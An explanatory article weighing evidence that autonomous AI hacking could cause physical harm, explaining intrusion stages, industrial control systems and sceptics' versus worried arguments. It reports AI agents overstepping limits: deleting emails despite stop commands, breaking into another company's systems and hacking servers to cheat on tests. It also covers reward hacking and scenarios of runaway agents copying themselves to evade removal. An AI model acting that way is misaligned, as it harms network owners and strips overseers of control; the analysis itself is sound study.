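# Autonomous AI hacking and physical harm: the evidence and the case for dismissing the danger

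## What hacking, malware and physical harm mean here

Autonomous AI hacking is computer intrusion in which an AI system does most of the work that a human hacker would otherwise do. Intrusion means gaining and using access to a computer network without permission. AI agents can do this. They are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and they choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Such agents now find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them and move through networks with little human help. People disagree about whether this kind of hacking can physically harm people who aren't using a computer.

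Part of the disagreement comes from loose terms. "Hacking" covers both reading a stranger's email and wrecking a power station, and a "cyberattack on a water company" may be the theft of a customer list. "Physical harm" is a narrower term that means damage to equipment or goods, injury, or death, and excludes lost data or money.

### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. It sorts attacks on office networks by 15 goals an attacker may have along the way, from gathering information about the target to destroying its data. MITRE adds to the catalogue as new attacks occur. Its *Updates* (2026) lists campaigns against US water utilities and a separate AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the additions of October 2026. Few intrusions need all 15 goals, and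 attackers often return to earlier ones, but most intrusions follow a recognisable order. In an invented example, a criminal group sets out to attack a town's water company, beginning with the office that sends out the bills.

The group first needs a way in. Assante and Lee (2015) point out in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* that much of the preparation uses search engines, public announcements and social media profiles. The company therefore has little chance of noticing it. The group looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Suppose the office's document reader mishandles a certain kind of malformed file. A file built to trigger that mistake is an exploit, which is a program or sequence of inputs that makes use of a vulnerability. The group emails the file to a billing clerk, who opens it. If the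 maker of the document reader does not yet know of the flaw, no fix exists, and security specialists call the vulnerability a zero-day. An old, well-known vulnerability works just as well if the company never installed the fix.

The opened file gives the group brief control of one computer. To keep that control, the group installs malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take control of a computer against its owner's wishes. This malware restarts whenever the clerk's computer does and contacts the group for instructions. According to Assante and Lee, capable attackers often set up several such connections so that they keep their access if the defenders find one.

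The clerk's account can open invoices and not much else, so the group looks for passwords, for instance by using malware that records what people type. Real account names and passwords also make an intruder harder to detect, as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains, and can let the intruder create more accounts. With an administrator's password, the group can move from the clerk's computer to a file server, and from there to the computers of the people who run the network. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* describes how attackers often have to explore and pass through several systems and accounts before they find what they want.

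Finally, the group does what it set out to do. It may copy the customer records, scramble the company's files with ransomware (malware that makes files unreadable until the owner pays), or look for a connection to the pumps.

An intrusion doesn't require exploits or malware. An attacker who has an employee's password for remote access can log in, and Assante and Lee observe that an administration tool already on newer Windows computers is enough for an intruder to work with. An AI system that writes poor malware might therefore still be a competent intruder. Writing excellent malware is also not enough if the system has no way to deliver it.

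Reverse engineering means figuring out how a program or device works from the finished product, without its source code or design. Attackers mostly do this before the intrusion and away from the target. Software makers usually ship programs as machine instructions that people can barely read, and an attacker who reconstructs the logic may find a vulnerability in it. Defenders reverse engineer captured malware to learn what it does. Reverse engineering can be harder to avoid when attacking industrial equipment, because some makers use private communication formats that an attacker has to decipher before sending a meaningful command.

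Even a simple intrusion takes many steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, uses two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. The attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and the attack on an industrial control system has 7, though the steps may differ in difficulty between the two. Small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent got each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, and one mistake ended the attempt, it would finish only about 19% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so these figures are too low for an agent that recovers well, though they are too high where a clumsy mistake alerts the defenders.

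### Office IT and operational technology

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and software that monitor and control physical equipment, unlike office IT, which handles information. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US standards agency NIST, includes in OT the systems that run factories, power grids, pipelines, railways and the heating and door locks of large buildings.

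A single water pump shows the main parts. The pump lifts water into a tank above the town, and a sensor measures the level in the tank. The sensor is connected to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares the level with a target set by the staff, then starts the pump when the tank runs low and stops it when the tank is full. The operator can see the level and change the target on a screen in the control room, but normally nobody needs to intervene.

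There may also be a safety system, separate from this loop, that shuts equipment down when it leaves safe limits. For the pump, it could be a second sensor near the top of the tank, wired to a switch that cuts the pump's power whatever the PLC commands. Finally, there is a valve with a handwheel that isn't connected to any network, so somebody has to drive out and turn it.

Suppose the criminal group reaches the PLC and raises the target, so that the pump keeps running when the tank is full. An attentive operator would see the level climbing, unless the group also falsified the reading on the screen. Even then, the second sensor would cut the power, unless the group had disabled that too. In its catalogue for industrial systems, MITRE separates the goal of manipulating or damaging the control of the process from the goal of keeping safety functions and operators from responding to the danger.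 An attacker who wants serious damage will often need to do both.

The protection the safety system gives depends on how the engineers built it. Stouffer and colleagues explain that designers historically kept such systems physically separate from the ordinary controls, but some modern products combine the two or let them communicate. Assante and Lee warn that putting both on one network greatly reduces the effort an attacker needs.

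Some differences between IT and OT make OT easier to attack. An office computer lasts three to five years, and its owner can usually install a security fix and restart it easily. Stouffer and colleagues put the usual life of OT at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Some of it runs on operating systems that their makers no longer support, and older devices may lack encryption or password protection. Owners often have to plan a shutdown days or weeks ahead. Much of this equipment was once isolated, but companies have since connected it to office networks and opened it to remote maintenance, so intruders have more ways to reach it and exploit its old flaws.

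Assante and Lee divide an attack on industrial equipment into two stages. In the first, the attacker breaks in and gathers information about the plant. In the second, the attacker develops an attack for that site, tests it on similar equipment (which may mean buying some) and then carries it out. The second stage takes knowledge of the physical process and the safety design, and it may come long after the first. Crude disruption is much easier than controlled damage. It can even happen by accident, because trying to identify the devices on an industrial network may interrupt communications that the equipment needs. The first stage is sometimes unnecessary, because some owners connect industrial devices directly to the internet.

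### Five grades of harm

A water company can suffer very different things from an attack, and it helps to grade them by what is lost.

| Grade | Harm | Example at a water company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost data or money | Thieves copy customer records or extort a ransom |
| 2 | Interrupted service | The pumps stop and the taps run dry for an afternoon |
| 3 | Damaged equipment or goods | A pump motor burns out |
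| 4 | Injury or death | A bursting pipe injures a worker |
| 5 | Mass casualties | Unsafe water poisons a large part of the town |

Only grades 3 to 5 count as physical harm. Interrupted service is harder to classify. A power cut breaks nothing by itself, but a long one in winter can kill people, and it then belongs in grade 4 or 5, depending on the results. Damage to equipment can also endanger people. According to MITRE's *Damage to Property*, severe damage and disruption to a control system may lead to a loss of safety.

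Grade 3 need not involve an explosion. Assante and Lee mention attackers who change the proportions of a mixture so that a factory's product is unusable, or who slowly lower the quality of its goods. No fixed number of victims separates grade 4 from grade 5. Emergency planners commonly speak of mass casualties when there are more injured people than local services can treat, and that is a reasonable rule of thumb.

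People arguing about hacking often mix up the grades. Cyberattacks rarely kill people, but that is about grades 4 and 5 and doesn't show how often attacks break machines. A report that hackers "hit" a power company may describe only grade 1.

### AI tools, directed attacks and unsanctioned actions

AI's role in an attack varies just as much. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes three scenarios in which civilians join a cyber conflict. In the first, a volunteer hacker uses a language model as a tool to draft a program that floods a military target with traffic, then edits the draft and launches the attack by hand. In the second, an agent proposes each step of an intrusion and a person approves it. In the third, a person gives a team of agents a broad goal, starts them and leaves the rest to the software.

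An attack is directed if a person chooses the aim or target and an AI agent carries out most of the steps, whether the person approves each step or walks away after launch. For legal reasons, Saito and colleagues ask how much of the decision-making the person has fixed at launch. The usual test for whether a civilian has taken a direct part in hostilities depends on a close causal link between that person's act and the harm, and they argue that the test fails when software makes the decisive choices after the person has left.

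The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a real case between the two, in which an intruder used an AI developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort and left the critical decisions to people. Removing those people would matter mainly for scale, because an attacker could then run more operations than the available staff could supervise.

An unsanctioned action is a harmful step that an AI agent takes and that nobody asked for or allowed. It can be mundane. Saito and colleagues describe an agent that was told only to suggest which emails to delete, but began deleting them and ignored repeated commands to stop. It can also be an intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) referred to "dangerous actions that no human directed" after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during internal tests in July 2026.

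Autonomy and bad intent are separate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, has one category for misuse and another for autonomous action without an adversary. It also classifies autonomy by the authority the agent exercised in the event, regardless of how the product was advertised. A single operation can involve both misuse and unsanctioned action. If a criminal sends an agent to steal files from a supplier and the agent, without being told to, also enters the network of a hospital that the supplier sells to, the theft is a directed attack and the entry into the hospital's network is an unsanctioned action.

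### From intrusion to physical harm

People who worry that AI hacking could hurt someone are making a claim with four links:

1. The AI system can break in.
2. It reaches something that matters.
3. The effect is physical.
4. Defences do not stop it.

At the water company, the first link fails if the clerk's computer has the latest security fixes and the group finds no other way in. The second fails if no connection leads from the billing office to the pumps. The third fails if the tank has an overflow pipe that carries excess water safely to a stream, because the group may then control the PLC without doing any damage. The fourth fails if the second sensor cuts the power or a worker reaches the handwheel in time. Any one of these failures blocks that route to harm, however skilful the AI system is at the other three links.

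The probability that one attempt causes harm is the product of the probabilities of the four links, each calculated assuming the earlier links held. If each probability were one half, one attempt in sixteen would cause harm, and if any link never held, none would. Automation allows more attempts. A route with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent tries. But tries are not independent when they all face the same obstacle, and repeated hacking attempts can't open a valve that only turns by hand.

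An AI system that could not damage industrial equipment might still be able to injure people, and a hospital attack is the clearest example. Doctors and nurses depend on ordinary computers for test results, drug allergies and scan appointments. Ransomware that makes those records unreadable breaks no machine, but ambulances may have to go elsewhere and treatment may start late, which can be enough to harm a patient with a stroke or a severe infection. The attacker needs to reach only the office network. The defences are also different, and include backups, paper records and neighbouring hospitals with spare capacity.

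## The case for dismissing the danger

People who think AI hacking poses little physical danger rely on seven arguments, though hardly anyone makes all seven. The writers behind them were often answering different questions. Michael Shermer, Noah Smith and Scott Aaronson wrote about whether AI would wipe out humanity. That is much harder than injuring someone, and in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND doubts that AI could easily do it. Thomas Rid and other political scientists asked whether computer attacks amount to war, and most of them wrote before AI could carry out an attack.

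The arguments can still support one another, because a sceptic needs to be right about only one of the four links between intrusion and physical harm, as long as that link fails on every route. For example, someone who accepts that AI can break into a water company's office network may still doubt that it would reach the pumps.

### Software has no body

A language model produces text, and text can't physically hurt anyone by itself. Noah Smith (2023) made this argument in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Smith, who writes mainly about economics, listed six ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and extermination by robots, and found "no plausible mechanism" by which a large language model (LLM) could cause any of them. He argued that a model could advise an officer to launch missiles, but the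 missiles would launch only if the officer obeyed. Robots don't act by reading paragraphs of text, unless someone designs them very foolishly. A terrorist could ask a model how to make a weapon, but the model would only repeat what a determined reader could find in a library.

Smith also doubted the intrusion. He thought models could not operate a bank's systems or disguise their internet address unless engineers built and trained them specifically for that.

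Milton Mueller, who studies information policy at Georgia Tech, makes a broader version of the argument in a paper that Neuroscience News summarises in *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*. He calls it a fallacy to assume that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. An AI system in a data centre would need something like robots to act for it, as well as electricity and maintenance, and people supply all of these. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, made a related complaint in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason* (2023). He wrote that the causal story leading from training a new model to the death of his children had "a few too many gaps".

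Smith has since withdrawn much of his version. In December 2025, he wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that he was still not very afraid that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. In February 2026, he wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that humanity's destiny was mostly out of its hands. He explained the change that same month in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He thinks he was right about the chatbots of early 2023 but wrong about the models underneath them. He had not foreseen that models would write and run programs from start to finish. Computer code is also a language, and it is easier to learn than most because a computer can check whether the code works.

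That opened up routes to harm that Smith had left off his list. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines run on software, so an AI system that broke in or sent out a malicious update could stop them, and in his scenario people would begin to starve within weeks. This isn't among his greatest fears, because he expects people could use a rival AI system to repair the damage. He worries more about a terrorist who uses AI to design viruses and hack the automated laboratories that could make them. He still holds one part of his old argument, that robotics is rudimentary and AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years.

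A human hacker in another country also has no physical presence at a water company and has to act through the company's own pumps. The argument that AI can't cause physical harm because it has no body therefore assumes either that wrong commands can't make existing machines do serious harm, or that every command passes through a person before it reaches a machine.

### Someone can switch it off

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017) that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of ifs and collapses if any one of them fails. He quoted a version by the engineer Alan Winfield in which the last "if" is that people fail to pull the plug. He also quoted Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.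 The AI company DeepMind had already worked on an off switch, nicknamed the "big red button". Shermer thought there would be plenty of time to install such safeguards, because AI had developed much more slowly than people had predicted.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a critical essay from April 2023, groups Shermer with Smith and Aaronson and sums up their view as "Just turn the computer off, bro". The summary fits Shermer fairly well but is unfair to Aaronson, who was reluctant to unplug an AI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he wrote that he felt people were asking him to fear a mind for being cleverer than his own, and perhaps to unplug it "using the physical muscles that I have and it lacks", which reminded him of school bullies. He was calm because he thought AI might well arrive as a set of tools that could no more plot against people than Windows 11 can, and because he put the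 chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%.

The two men's views have since diverged. Shermer's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, published in Skeptic in July 2024, gives seven reasons to think that AI is very likely not an existential threat. By then he was relying less on the switch and more on people having time to respond. He expected warning signs early enough for people to "grab the wheel", and he thought they could reprogram a system that developed an unforeseen motive. He also recommended a paper from the Center for AI Safety that lists malicious use and automated cyberwarfare among the risks that deserve discussion. In *Are We Building a God?*, a 2026 Skeptic podcast with the writer Robert Wright, he was still asking why a superintelligence would ever seek power.

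In August, Aaronson noted that AI systems were breaking out of their test environments and hacking servers to steal data, as people had once been ridiculed for predicting. He added, as good news for the sceptics, that these systems had so far killed nobody and had not shut down or destroyed any real-world infrastructure. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written in September, Aaronson (2026) says that he was wrong about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI will kill everyone, was right.

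An off switch only helps if somebody notices the attack before the damage, knows which computers the AI system is running on, controls those computers and wants to stop the attack. In a directed attack, the person best placed to turn the system off is the attacker. The victim can disconnect its own network instead, which may be enough, but that is a serious step for a hospital or a water company. So the argument depends on defenders being faster than the attack, and on AI systems being unable to keep running on machines their owners don't control.

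### Industrial systems are separate, obscure and hard to manipulate

Even if nobody reaches the switch in time, an intruder still has to make a machine do something harmful. This argument is based on Assante and Lee's second stage, in which the attacker studies one particular plant and develops an attack for it. An intruder who has a password for the billing office can't learn from it which valve matters, and the office may have no connection to that valve.

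Thomas Rid, a political scientist, uses Stuxnet to show how difficult cyberattacks are, though people who worry about such attacks often cite it too. The malware, which came to light in 2010, sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. According to a summary of Rid's argument in The Wilson Quarterly (2012), its designers needed impeccable intelligence about where and how to deliver it, and they probably spent a great deal of money. Few would-be saboteurs have that kind of information or budget.

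In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the security researcher Lennart Maschmeyer turned this difficulty into a general theory. He argues that an attacker wants speed, intensity and control, but that more of one tends to mean less of the others. Speed is how soon the operation takes effect, intensity is how much damage it does, and control is how far the attacker can decide what happens and to whom.

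The trade-off comes from the way hacking works. An intruder secretly uses flaws in a system to make it act against its owner. As Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, learning how the system works and finding those flaws takes time. The intruder must also stay hidden, because a victim who discovers the operation can cancel the stolen passwords, fix the flaws and remove the malware. An intruder who hurries learns less about the system and is more likely to be discovered.

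A group that wants to attack the water company within days can scramble whatever files it finds. To burst a particular pipe at a particular hour, it may have to study the pumps undetected for months. Malware that spreads by itself could cause a lot of damage quickly, but the group would have little control over who was harmed.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, including five major disruptive operations by Russia, and found that the operations had little strategic value. In the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, he predicts that such operations will have modest strategic value.

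Healey (2022) objected that the low estimate of the usefulness of cyber operations left out several key factors. In his reply, Maschmeyer (2022) agreed that states can use these operations in many situations but maintained that any that rely on secret exploitation face the trilemma. Such operations therefore become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

An article in War on the Rocks about US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, raises an objection that is harder for the sceptic to answer. It accepts that the command's operations take weeks or months when a crisis calls for hours, but attributes this to a culture of patience the organisation inherited from an intelligence agency. If the way people organise their work causes the delay, software that does the work might remove much of it. AI would help less if operations are slow because every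 plant is different and mistakes give the intruder away.

The case for dismissing the danger depends on the factual claims that barriers between office networks and industrial equipment actually exist, and that AI can't do, or greatly speed up, the work of studying an unfamiliar plant.

### Cyberattacks have hardly ever killed anyone

The sceptics' best evidence is probably the long record of failed predictions of disaster. In *AI and Cyber* (2025), published by the British defence institute RUSI, the researcher Tom Johansmeyer traces the alarm back to 1993, when two RAND analysts announced that cyberwar was coming. In 2010 *The Economist* illustrated a cover story on cyberwar with a city skyline under attack. Leon Panetta, as US defence secretary, later warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", but no such attack has come.

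Rid (2012) explained in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* why he did not expect cyberwar. He defined an act of war as potentially lethal, instrumental (it uses force to make an opponent do something) and political in purpose. Cyberwar would be such an act carried out through malicious code. Rid found no known case that met all three conditions, and he concluded that the politically motivated attacks were sophisticated forms of sabotage, espionage and subversion, activities as old as war.

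Rid's thesis is about war, and it allows for a good deal of harm. If a criminal's ransomware killed a patient, the death would not count against the thesis because it would have no political purpose. Sabotage can also wreck expensive machinery without meeting his definition of war.

Erik Gartzke, another political scientist, argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that cyberwar by itself can't conquer territory and usually can't coerce a government. *Making Sense of Cyberwar*, a short policy version from the Belfer Center, describes the problem as turning virtual harm into tangible benefits. If a country blacks out an enemy's capital for a night, the lights come back on, the enemy is angry, and the attacker has gained nothing unless its army was ready to use the confusion. States with strong armies are best placed to do that, so Gartzke expects cyberwar to help countries that are already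 powerful. His reasoning covers attackers who want political results and can weigh what they would gain and lose. It is much less reassuring about people who simply want to cause destruction, or about an AI agent that does damage while pursuing another goal.

In the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, offers a broader explanation for why cyberattacks have not caused a catastrophe. He observes that official statistics in most developed countries tend to attribute no deaths to cyberattacks, although researchers have linked some deaths to ransomware in hospitals. He attributes the lack of a catastrophe to an equilibrium with three parts.

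One argument for dismissing the danger is that people do not rely entirely on computers for human safety. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled and diverted huge numbers of flights, but the aircraft already in the air landed safely with backup communications and manual flying. Similarly, trains should stop if the signals fail. Hackers can therefore cause chaos in transport without causing mass casualties, and Martin thinks the same is true of most sectors other than healthcare.

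The equilibrium also depends on capable attackers being scarce. Almost anyone can carry out a basic intrusion, but operations such as Stuxnet, or Russia's sabotage of the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, take years of preparation, skilled people, covert infrastructure and some luck. The states that can do this also consider the consequences. American officials believe China could launch devastating attacks on US infrastructure, but they consider this unlikely outside a serious confrontation, probably over Taiwan. Defenders can also use the same tools and techniques as attackers, so neither side has gained a lasting advantage.

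Martin then asks whether AI will upset the balance. He is fairly relaxed about safety, because societies can choose to keep people in charge and maintain backups. He also sees no reason to assume that defenders will fall behind. But he describes the scarcity of capable attackers as the "most worrying and fraying part of the equilibrium". He thinks AI creates no magical new weapons, but it improves some malicious tools and makes attacks cheaper and easier. The new owners of those tools may be less cautious than governments. Terrorist groups have long wanted powerful cyber capabilities but have never acquired them. Martin sees a warning in Pegasus, the phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which gave many buyers a capability normally associated with the most advanced states.

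The low number of recorded deaths is a reason to dismiss the danger only if the record is accurate and the causes of the low toll persist. Martin points out that it is difficult to say whether an attack killed a patient who was already critically ill. Easier hacking may change little if deaths have been rare because machines fail safely, but it could change a lot if the reason is that few groups had the skill and those few held back.

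### AI does only what people direct it to do

In 2023 Smith wrote that language models "only do it when you tell them to". When a person typed something, the models of the time ran and then stopped. He argued that people act spontaneously because they constantly take in sights, sounds and thoughts, while a model received one narrow kind of input when a human chose to provide it.

Shermer argued from motives in his 2017 article, borrowing a point from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks stories of AI takeover project the psychology of a domineering man onto intelligence in general. People evolved a drive to compete for status and territory, but computers did not develop that way, so a machine could be very good at solving problems and have no wish to dominate anybody.

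Mueller has a more technical answer for cases in which AI appears to disobey. He discusses an AI system that learned to circle the course in a boat-racing video game, collecting points. Its designers wanted it to win the race but had rewarded it for points. Mueller blames the badly designed reward, not a machine with a will of its own. He has seen companies treat regulations in much the same way, following the letter of a rule while doing something harmful. With a machine, he says, computer scientists can correct the program.

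In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to change the world only as fast as people and institutions adapt. A new method has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it, which can take decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because of regulation and the need for testing. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, since an extremely capable system may still be able to affect only what people have connected it to.

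They take misuse seriously but doubt that developers can prevent it by making the model itself safe. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. They would put most of the protection in email filters, secure software and other defences that an attacker has to get through.

For hacking, all this depends on AI agents doing only what people have asked for and allowed. If an agent strays, the owner of the network it breaks into suffers the same intrusion whether the agent has a will of its own or was given bad instructions, though the difference matters to anyone trying to fix the agent. Aaronson noted in August 2026 that the AI systems then hacking servers were doing it to cheat on tests they had been given, and had no strange goals of their own. Mueller could fairly call that a fault in the reward, but nobody had asked for the hacking. If agents do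 stay within their instructions, the danger depends on who gives those instructions, which leads back to Martin's worry about new attackers.

### Demonstrations are staged or oversold

Johansmeyer thinks the fear of AI-driven cyberattacks is more dangerous than the attacks. He says governments that treat AI as a security emergency too early may escalate conflicts needlessly and neglect problems that are hurting people now. Warnings about AI and hacking often contain words such as "could" and "may", which he takes as a sign that the people giving them are extrapolating from little experience. He argues that fear of cyberwar grew in the same way, and that years of contrary evidence have done little to reduce it.

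James Lewis, a cybersecurity researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that cyber catastrophe captures the imagination but "as analysis, it remains entirely imaginary". His point is that anyone can describe a chain of events that ends in a citywide blackout, and a vivid description makes the chain feel likely. The description doesn't show that an attacker could complete each step, or would want to.

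Sceptics have reasons to discount demonstrations of AI hacking, even though a demonstration is better evidence than a story. A cyber range built to test attacks must contain at least one way through so that an attack can succeed, while a real network may contain none that the attacker can find. The people who set up a test also choose the target, the tools and the number of attempts. An AI company that announces an alarming ability is also advertising a powerful product, and a security company that repeats the announcement has protection to sell. The public can therefore get an exaggerated picture even if nobody lies. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI tests in general, arguing that passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

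Sceptics risk discounting all evidence of danger. Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss each new ability as soon as it arrives and name another that would really impress them. Sceptics can avoid this by saying in advance what evidence would change their minds, such as an AI system with no inside information breaking into a working company network with active defenders. Their argument depends on the claim that AI systems do much worse under those conditions than in tests.

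### Defenders gain as much as attackers

A program that finds vulnerabilities works as well for defenders as for attackers. Martin gives the example of vulnerability scanning, which means searching large parts of the internet for systems that lack the fix for a known flaw. Criminals use it to find potential victims, whom defenders can find and warn in the same way. When defenders detect a new flaw or piece of malware, the security industry usually publishes a remedy that everyone can use.

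Defenders have some advantages. A software maker has the source code, while an outside attacker may have to reverse engineer the finished program. The maker can also search for flaws before release, and a single repair can protect every customer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated searches for vulnerabilities to favour defenders for reasons like these. Johansmeyer quotes Steven Rehn, the chief technology officer of US Army Cyber Command, who thinks AI is starting to shift the traditional advantage of attackers back to defenders. In 2012, before today's AI, The Wilson Quarterly reported in its summary of Rid that the advantage might be shifting to the defence.

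But attackers can reverse engineer a published fix to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Martin says the results of vulnerability scanning depend partly on whether the people who receive warnings act on them. He expects defenders to keep up with attackers only if governments keep specialists on staff and the private security industry continues to thrive.

Even if AI finds as many flaws for defenders as for attackers, the argument holds only if fixes reach vulnerable machines before exploits do. A large software company can update its own servers within hours, but a water company can rarely update a pump's controller that quickly.

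## The case for taking the danger seriously

People who think AI hacking could physically hurt someone disagree about who the attacker would be. Some worry about criminals and minor states using AI to gain new hacking skills. Others worry about armed forces that build autonomous hacking systems, or about AI agents that escape human control. These worries rest on different facts, so someone can find the first convincing and the last far-fetched.

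### Weak attackers with rare skills

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's Threat Intelligence Group, thinks industrial systems are losing a protection that sceptics rely on, which is that the systems are hard to understand. According to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese report on that summer's security conferences, he argues that much of their safety came from obscurity, because only a few specialists knew enough to attack them. An attacker can now have an AI agent learn the system and carry out the attack. Hultquist expects groups one level below the best state hackers to gain abilities that only those states used to have.

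Suppose the criminal group at the water company reaches the PLC that runs the pump but can't tell what its settings do. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks says attackers once might have had to obtain the device itself or study technical manuals (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). The group could instead get answers immediately from a language model trained on or given the manuals. That would help most with tailoring an attack to a particular plant. The experts Sabin interviewed don't think AI has fundamentally changed how hackers get in.

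Before today's AI agents existed, Cary and Cebul predicted in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that modelling an industrial process with machine learning would help skilled attackers but not weaker ones. Recent tests give mixed evidence on whether AI helps weaker attackers. In a laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios on industrial systems they had not seen before, according to Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026). In a test by the security company Forescout, the AI model Claude helped adapt an exploit from one programmable logic controller (PLC) to another, and the work accidentally destroyed the hardware. But Claude still needed significant human guidance, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security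 Test* (2026), so a novice might have got stuck.

Obscurity may also have offered less protection than Hultquist implies. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to Iran, that has attacked PLCs in American government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026. The group needed no exploit because it could use the equipment makers' own configuration software. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, blames such intrusions on four or five decades of postponed maintenance. An attacker needs little specialist knowledge to disrupt a PLC that is on the internet with its default password.

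Deliberately damaging a machine takes more knowledge, and some attackers are collecting it from the plants. The industrial security company Dragos has found several groups copying configuration files and studying control loops, such as the one linking the tank's sensor to the pump. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Dragos says this removes the "last practical barrier" that kept intruders from doing physical damage. AI may therefore be speeding up a move toward physical attacks that had already begun.

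### States that build autonomous attackers

Hultquist's argument requires only an attacker who holds a grudge or wants a ransom. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) make the more ambitious argument that states will build agents that plan and carry out cyber operations with no human involvement, and that losing control of one could be catastrophic. They reserve the word "catastrophe" for very large disasters, and place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of that range.

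Dubber and Lazar first consider whether such attacks are feasible. The arms company Lockheed Martin divides a cyberattack into seven stages, and they cite AI tools that can carry out the first six with little or no human help. They call the seventh, in which the attacker carries out its aim, the weakest link. An agent that solves well-defined puzzles may still struggle in a messy real network. They propose an "operations module", a planning system that directs other AI models specialised in tasks such as research and writing exploits. In 2025 a reliable module was only a possibility, and they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent.

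In Dubber and Lazar's worked example, a state tells an agent to disrupt an election. The agent learns from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before polling day, so it wipes the servers eight days before polling day. This shows how an agent might time an attack, but the damage is lost data and disruption. Dubber and Lazar give no comparable example of an attack on a power station or a pump, so they largely assume the third of the four links, the physical effect.

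Dubber and Lazar think states have a motive to use AI hacking agents because they value the power to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. This would appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* adds that an attacker can deny responsibility for a cyberattack and adjust its effects, from temporary disruption to permanent damage. Dubber and Lazar expect the resulting arms race to push states into using agents before testing them properly.

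Gartzke's doubts about the political value of cyberattacks apply here. A dead hand also deters only rivals who believe it works. A state could prove that it works by revealing its exploits, but this would let rivals fix the flaws. If the state announced the weapon and kept the details secret, rivals would have to trust its claim that the weapon works.

The last step in the argument is that a runaway agent would be worse than a runaway tank, which runs out of fuel and ammunition. An agent could copy itself to computers in many countries, split a large model across several machines and replace any parts that defenders removed. Defenders could never be certain they had found every copy. Dubber and Lazar admit that slow connections between the machines would limit such an agent, but they consider this an engineering problem that well-resourced states could solve within a few years.

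They also answer three objections. To people who think autonomous agents are too brittle, they reply that network traffic comes in labelled, standard formats, which are easier to interpret than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs released in 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage without adapting. To people who think defenders would notice such large models being copied, they reply that thieves have repeatedly moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks unnoticed. This answer is weaker, because running a large model on stolen hardware for months gives defenders more chances to notice than copying files once does. To people who think an international ban would work, they reply that they doubt it, because states can't easily verify a ban and code spreads much more readily than uranium.

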